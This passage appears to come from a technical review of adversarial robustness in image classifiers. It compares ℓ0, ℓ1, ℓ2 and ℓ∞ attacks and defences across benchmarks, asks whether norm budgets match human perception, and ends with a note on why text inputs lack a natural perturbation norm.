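| SLIDE | 66.6% | 35.1% | 19.7% |
| FAB | 67.5% | 39.9% | 31.1% |

Accuracy varies between attacks by 6 points on the first network, 16 on the second and 18 on the third. More computation narrows these differences but does not eliminate them. On the network trained under ℓ2, accuracy was between 27.5% and 36.4% under longer runs of EAD, ALMA, SLIDE and B&B, and 27.0% under ℓ1-APGD with two losses. Weak ℓ1 attacks had also inflated published results. One defence with a reported ℓ1 accuracy of 59.6% had an accuracy of 7.6% under the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack.

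Weak attacks can also make adversarial training fail. Maini and colleagues found that training against an ordinary ℓ1 version of PGD masked the gradients and left less than 8% accuracy. The network in the table's first column was trained against ten steps of ℓ1-APGD and kept 60.3% accuracy under ℓ1 AutoAttack. Croce and Hein suspect that ordinary ℓ1 PGD always changes a similar number of values, so the network is never trained on points from the rest of the ball, but they did not test this.

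### Counting changed values under ℓ0

The ℓ0 norm is even harder for the attacker to optimize. It counts a change of 0.001 and a change of 1 alike, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The set of allowed perturbations isn't convex either, because the midpoint of two perturbations that each change a different ten values changes twenty. Finding the smallest ℓ0 perturbation is NP-hard.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

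ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true number of changed values when the changes are large. The sum also has a gradient. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values in the input, plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. The penalty is the logit gap plus 1 while the network is right, and zero once it is wrong. The search therefore mainly moves towards an error until it finds one, and then reduces the number of changed values.

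The smooth count alone would leave tiny changes almost everywhere, so after each step σ-zero erases every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, and σ-zero raises it a little if the current image fools the network and lowers it if not. σ-zero also divides each gradient by its largest entry and takes a first step of size 1, so after that step only the values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest remain changed. The step size then shrinks over the run, as in FMN.

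Five ℓ0 attacks were tested with up to 1,000 steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. One of them, VFGA, adds random noise to selected values.

| Attack | Median number of values changed | Success with at most 24 values | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% | 0.73 |
| B&B, from a misclassified image | 16 | 66.0% | 4.68 |
| VFGA | 24 | 51.1% | 0.59 |
| FMN | 26 | 48.9% | 0.59 |
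| PDPGD | 63 | 26.8% | 0.64 |

The weakest attack in the table needs nearly six times as many changes as the strongest. Under ℓ∞, iterative attacks on a network of this kind rarely differ by more than a few percent. The wide spread in the table agrees with the AttackBench results of Cinà and colleagues, where σ-zero also had a large lead.

Simple projection does badly under an ℓ0 budget. When allowed to change 24 values per image, a version of PGD that keeps only the largest changes after each step succeeded on 38.2% of the images, while σ-zero succeeded on 77.1%. Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, reached 72.5%. Two newer gradient attacks reached about 66%, so the gradient is useful, but keeping the largest changes seems to use it poorly. σ-zero was best or tied for best in 14 of 18 such comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three of the four losses were on one network trained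 for ℓ1 robustness.

### The 2026 frontier study

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on 30 published robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. All ten ImageNet networks and 12 of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained under ℓ∞, and the other eight under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or several norms together.

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, the related PDGD, and a new version of APGD. The new APGD adjusts its radius during the run, as FMN does, starting with a radius based on the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient. Most attacks also ran from five random starts, and all ran against each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run had 500 steps, or 1,000 queries counting forward and backward passes separately.

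The "attack frontier" consists of the smallest perturbation that any run found for each image. An attack's optimality index is its AttackBench score measured against this frontier. Scionis and colleagues then built sets of attacks for a fixed number of queries by repeatedly adding the run that raised the index most per query. They chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on the other 13.

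AutoAttack reports accuracy at one budget, so it was run at about ten budgets per network and the results were joined with straight lines. The table gives the scores on the 13 held-out networks. The last column compares accuracy at the usual budget, and a positive number means the new set of attacks found more errors than AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, range | AutoAttack, average | New set with 12,000 queries, average | Extra errors at the customary budget |
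|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 98.3–99.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% | −0.2 points |
| ℓ2 | 93.7–99.99% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 1.5 points |
| ℓ1 | 96.3–99.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 0.6 points |

Under ℓ0, where AutoAttack has no version to compare, the new set scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

The index somewhat favours the new sets, because their attacks also define the frontier. The straight lines may also understate AutoAttack's score where the true curve dips below them. The last column has neither problem and shows the same pattern. AutoAttack is hard to beat under ℓ∞ but misses more adversarial examples under ℓ2 and ℓ1. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network at an ℓ2 budget of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new set left 15.5%. The frontier could be too high for networks with masked gradients, since every attack in the pool uses gradients.

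Extra queries also help least under ℓ∞ and most under ℓ1. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average score by 0.28 points under ℓ∞, 0.73 under ℓ2 and 1.12 under ℓ1. Attacks under ℓ∞ get close to their best result with relatively few queries, while under ℓ1, attacks from new starting points keep finding smaller perturbations. Scionis and colleagues attribute the small ℓ∞ gain to how much researchers have studied that norm.

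The networks' training probably matters too. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained under ℓ2, AutoAttack averaged 99.3% under ℓ2, and the accuracy it measured at a budget of 0.5 was within 0.1 points of the new set's. On the 12 trained under ℓ∞, it averaged 97.8% and missed errors amounting to 0.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes the loss closer to linear inside the ball it covers. But this effect can't be the whole explanation, because AutoAttack also scored 99.7% under ℓ∞ on the networks trained under ℓ2.

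Relying on one good gradient attack is therefore riskier outside ℓ∞. The risk is modest with the best ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks but considerable with older ℓ1 or ℓ0 attacks.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Network rankings change with ε on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. In one ℓ2 example, a CIFAR-10 network trained against three norms kept 58.9% accuracy at the customary budget of 0.5, while one trained under ℓ∞ kept 71.1%, but the first network was ahead at larger budgets.

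Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the whole curve instead. Their defence optimality index is the area under a network's curve of accuracy against ε, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real network for that image. The two networks in the example score 60.4% and 59.5%. The index removes the need to choose ε but gives weight to large budgets that a user may not care about, so the curve itself is more informative.

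### Does robustness carry over to other norms?

The index shows how specialised the best CIFAR-10 networks are. The table takes the leading network in each norm and gives its score in all four, with its place among the 20:

| Leading network, by training norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 87.7% (1st) | 54.2% (16th) | 25.5% (14th) | 36.0% (13th) |
| ℓ2 | 54.5% (12th) | 82.0% (1st) | 64.1% (2nd) | 50.1% (5th) |
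| ℓ1 | 43.3% (16th) | 73.9% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 63.4% (3rd) |
| ℓ0 | 13.5% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 17.3% (18th) | 72.2% (1st) |

On ImageNet, where all the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the same three or four were the most robust in every norm. Among networks trained in the same norm, those that are more robust in one norm seem to be more robust in the others too.

The CIFAR-10 networks differ in size and training data as well as in norm. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, removed those differences by training one architecture in several ways. An image counts as robust in the last column only if it survives the attacks in all three norms:

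| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Worst of the three attacks | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in turn | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Robustness transfers well to ℓ2 but poorly between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Training on ℓ∞ attacks never includes pixel changes larger than 8/255, and training on ℓ1 attacks seldom includes changes spread over the whole image. Across ten ℓ∞-trained RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* found that accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞, and that ℓ1 was consistently the worst norm.

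The method in the last row of the table works without ℓ2 attacks because of the geometry of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside their union has a radius of only 0.22. But a linear classifier that is right at two points is also right everywhere on the line segment between them, so if it is robust in both balls, it is robust in their convex hull, which includes all the segments between points in the two balls. The hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about √(ε₁·ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) = 0.61, which is larger than the customary 0.5. The decision boundary of a deep network isn't flat, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by varying the two training budgets while keeping their product fixed. The ℓ2 robustness hardly changed, although the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44.

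The argument depends on the chosen budgets. *S2O* (2026), which adds a training penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best accuracy so far against all three norms together, first with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and then with 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The formula gives ℓ2 radii of 0.31 and 0.61, which are smaller than the ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, so ℓ2 robustness would not follow from robustness in the other two norms in either case.

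A network trained to resist attacks in one norm can quickly become robust to attacks in another. Croce and Hein trained a large ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three more epochs, alternating between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Further training can also quickly reduce robustness in a norm it leaves out. Three epochs of ℓ∞ training cut an ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 34.6% to 11.4%.

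Training against several norms helps a little with changes that no norm describes. Croce and Hein tried eight other attacks, including stickers, fog, snow and elastic distortions. The network trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in turn withstood all eight on 15.9% of images, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained in one norm. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but in the worst case every defence did worse than random guessing. This is a severe test, because the worst case depends on the strongest of the 180 settings.

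### Do norms measure what people see?

Norm balls are a poor stand-in for the set of changes that preserve a picture's content. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but has a large norm, while erasing a few important edges has a small norm and can change what people see.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows images of a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 leaves it readable but moves it 8.4 away, so the ℓ2 norm puts a different digit closer than a noisy copy of the same one. The ℓ∞ norm orders them correctly, with the different digit 0.996 away and the noisy copy 0.3 away, which is one reason he prefers it.

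In the most careful test, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues asked people to increase a change to a photograph until they could just notice it, and kept the answers of the 42 who passed attention checks. Two of the changes altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat by equal amounts, one at randomly scattered pixels and the other around the eyes. If each value changes by a, both changes have the norm a·288^(1/p), so if a p-norm predicted what people notice, they would notice both changes at the same a, whatever the value of p. The median was 62 brightness levels for the scattered change and 37 for the one around the eyes.

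Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives: the earth mover's (or Wasserstein) distance, a standard index of structural similarity, and distances inside a neural network. The earth mover's distance measures how much brightness has to move and how far, so it treats a small shift of the picture as a small change. The p-norm with p = 3 came closest to the human answers, although attackers hardly ever use it. The study used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original to compare, which real viewers often can't do.

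Two other experiments also found that norms did not match human judgments of altered images. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the altered images closest to an original. Their choices largely agreed with one another but differed from a ranking by ℓ1 size. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human scores for adversarial images and found that the usual norms did not correlate with those scores.

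Researchers disagree more about what should replace norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recommends LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they cause inside a neural network, and reports a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements. Sen and colleagues rejected network distances, but both findings can hold because the two tests measure different things. A distance can follow average visibility closely across many kinds of attack and still get particular pairs of changes wrong. Training with LPIPS has not settled the disagreement either. In the eight-attack test, a network trained that way withstood all eight attacks on 8.0% of images, about half the share for a network trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in turn.

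The main argument for norms is practical. A norm ball has an exact definition, projecting onto it takes little compute, and anyone can check whether a perturbation stays inside it. *RobustBench* (2020) could compare more than 80 networks only because they had all faced the same budgets. A perceptual distance depends on another network, which has weaknesses of its own. These are good reasons to use norms when comparing attacks or defences, but they don't make a budget of 8/255 a measure of safety. Sen and colleagues found that researchers rarely argue for a link between norm budgets and safety. Of 27 widely cited attack papers that used p-norms, about half gave no reason except that earlier papers had done so.

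### Inputs without a natural norm

Data other than images may have no human viewer whose perception a norm could approximate, so the limits on a perturbation have to come from the subject. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) studies records of network traffic, where a field such as the packet rate has a typical range for each kind of traffic, and keeps altered records within the ranges already observed for a class. An attacker can still use gradients and projections on such data, but a distance that adds packet rates to connection times has no obvious meaning.

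Text is even further from the image case. A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. The smallest possible change replaces a whole token, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. There is no small continuous ball around a sentence in which the loss could be nearly linear, no short step to repeat, and no nearest allowed point that is easy to compute. The gradient at one token describes the effect of tiny changes that real text can't make, and it may be a poor guide to the loss at a different token. The explanations for why image attacks reach similar losses all rely on small continuous changes, so they give no reason to expect different searches over text to reach similar losses.
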